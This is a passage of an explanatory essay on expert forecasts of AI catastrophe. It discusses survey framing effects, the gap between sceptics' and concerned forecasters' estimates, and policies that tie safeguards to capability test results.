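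The survey results give the framing objection some support. In the 2024 round, researchers gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same odds that every occupation would be automated by 2098. If a change of wording can move a date by 56 years, it could plausibly move a probability of extinction too. The three versions of the extinction question had a combined mean of 18.2 percent, almost the same as the general version alone, but all three mention extinction, so they don't show what researchers would say unprompted. In a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 percent named existential risk when asked an open question about their main worry. This doesn't contradict the other results, since a person can think a disaster has a 10 percent chance and still worry more about something more likely.

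Experience will not soon settle the disagreement between the sceptics, who put the risk of a catastrophe this century at 0.12 percent, and the concerned group, who put it at 20 percent. Even if the century passes without one, the evidence will favour the sceptics' estimate by only about 1.25 to 1. Forecasts of smaller harms can be checked sooner. The median expert on the institute's panel gave a 62 percent chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and a 25 percent chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Together, these figures imply roughly a 15 percent chance of such an event by 2031.

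Precautions also have drawbacks that people can overlook when they argue from the tail. In the TVW article, sceptics warn that rules written with doomsday in mind could favour large companies, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls centralised control of AI the biggest danger. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) therefore examines how much risk a well-meaning planner should accept for faster growth.

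IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports a rare comparison between security practitioners' estimates of AI risk and their own limits. Sixty-one percent thought the probability of an AI catastrophe was at or above the limit they would set for pushing to maintain American leadership in AI. Each of them could have been badly wrong about the probability, but the comparison at least shows how they would act on it.

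The critics are right that nobody can justify an estimate of 10 percent over one of 5 percent. The difference matters little for a cheap precaution that would be worthwhile at either figure, but it matters a great deal for an expensive one. The sceptical group's estimate of 0.12 percent is below even a 1 percent threshold.

A government can use forecasts tied to test results to act without first settling that dispute. In a study of biological risks, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models reached certain capabilities. A government could commit in advance to stricter safeguards once tests showed those capabilities. The institute also concluded that experts were underestimating what models could already do, so the commitment would have to depend on the tests rather than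 on experts' impressions.
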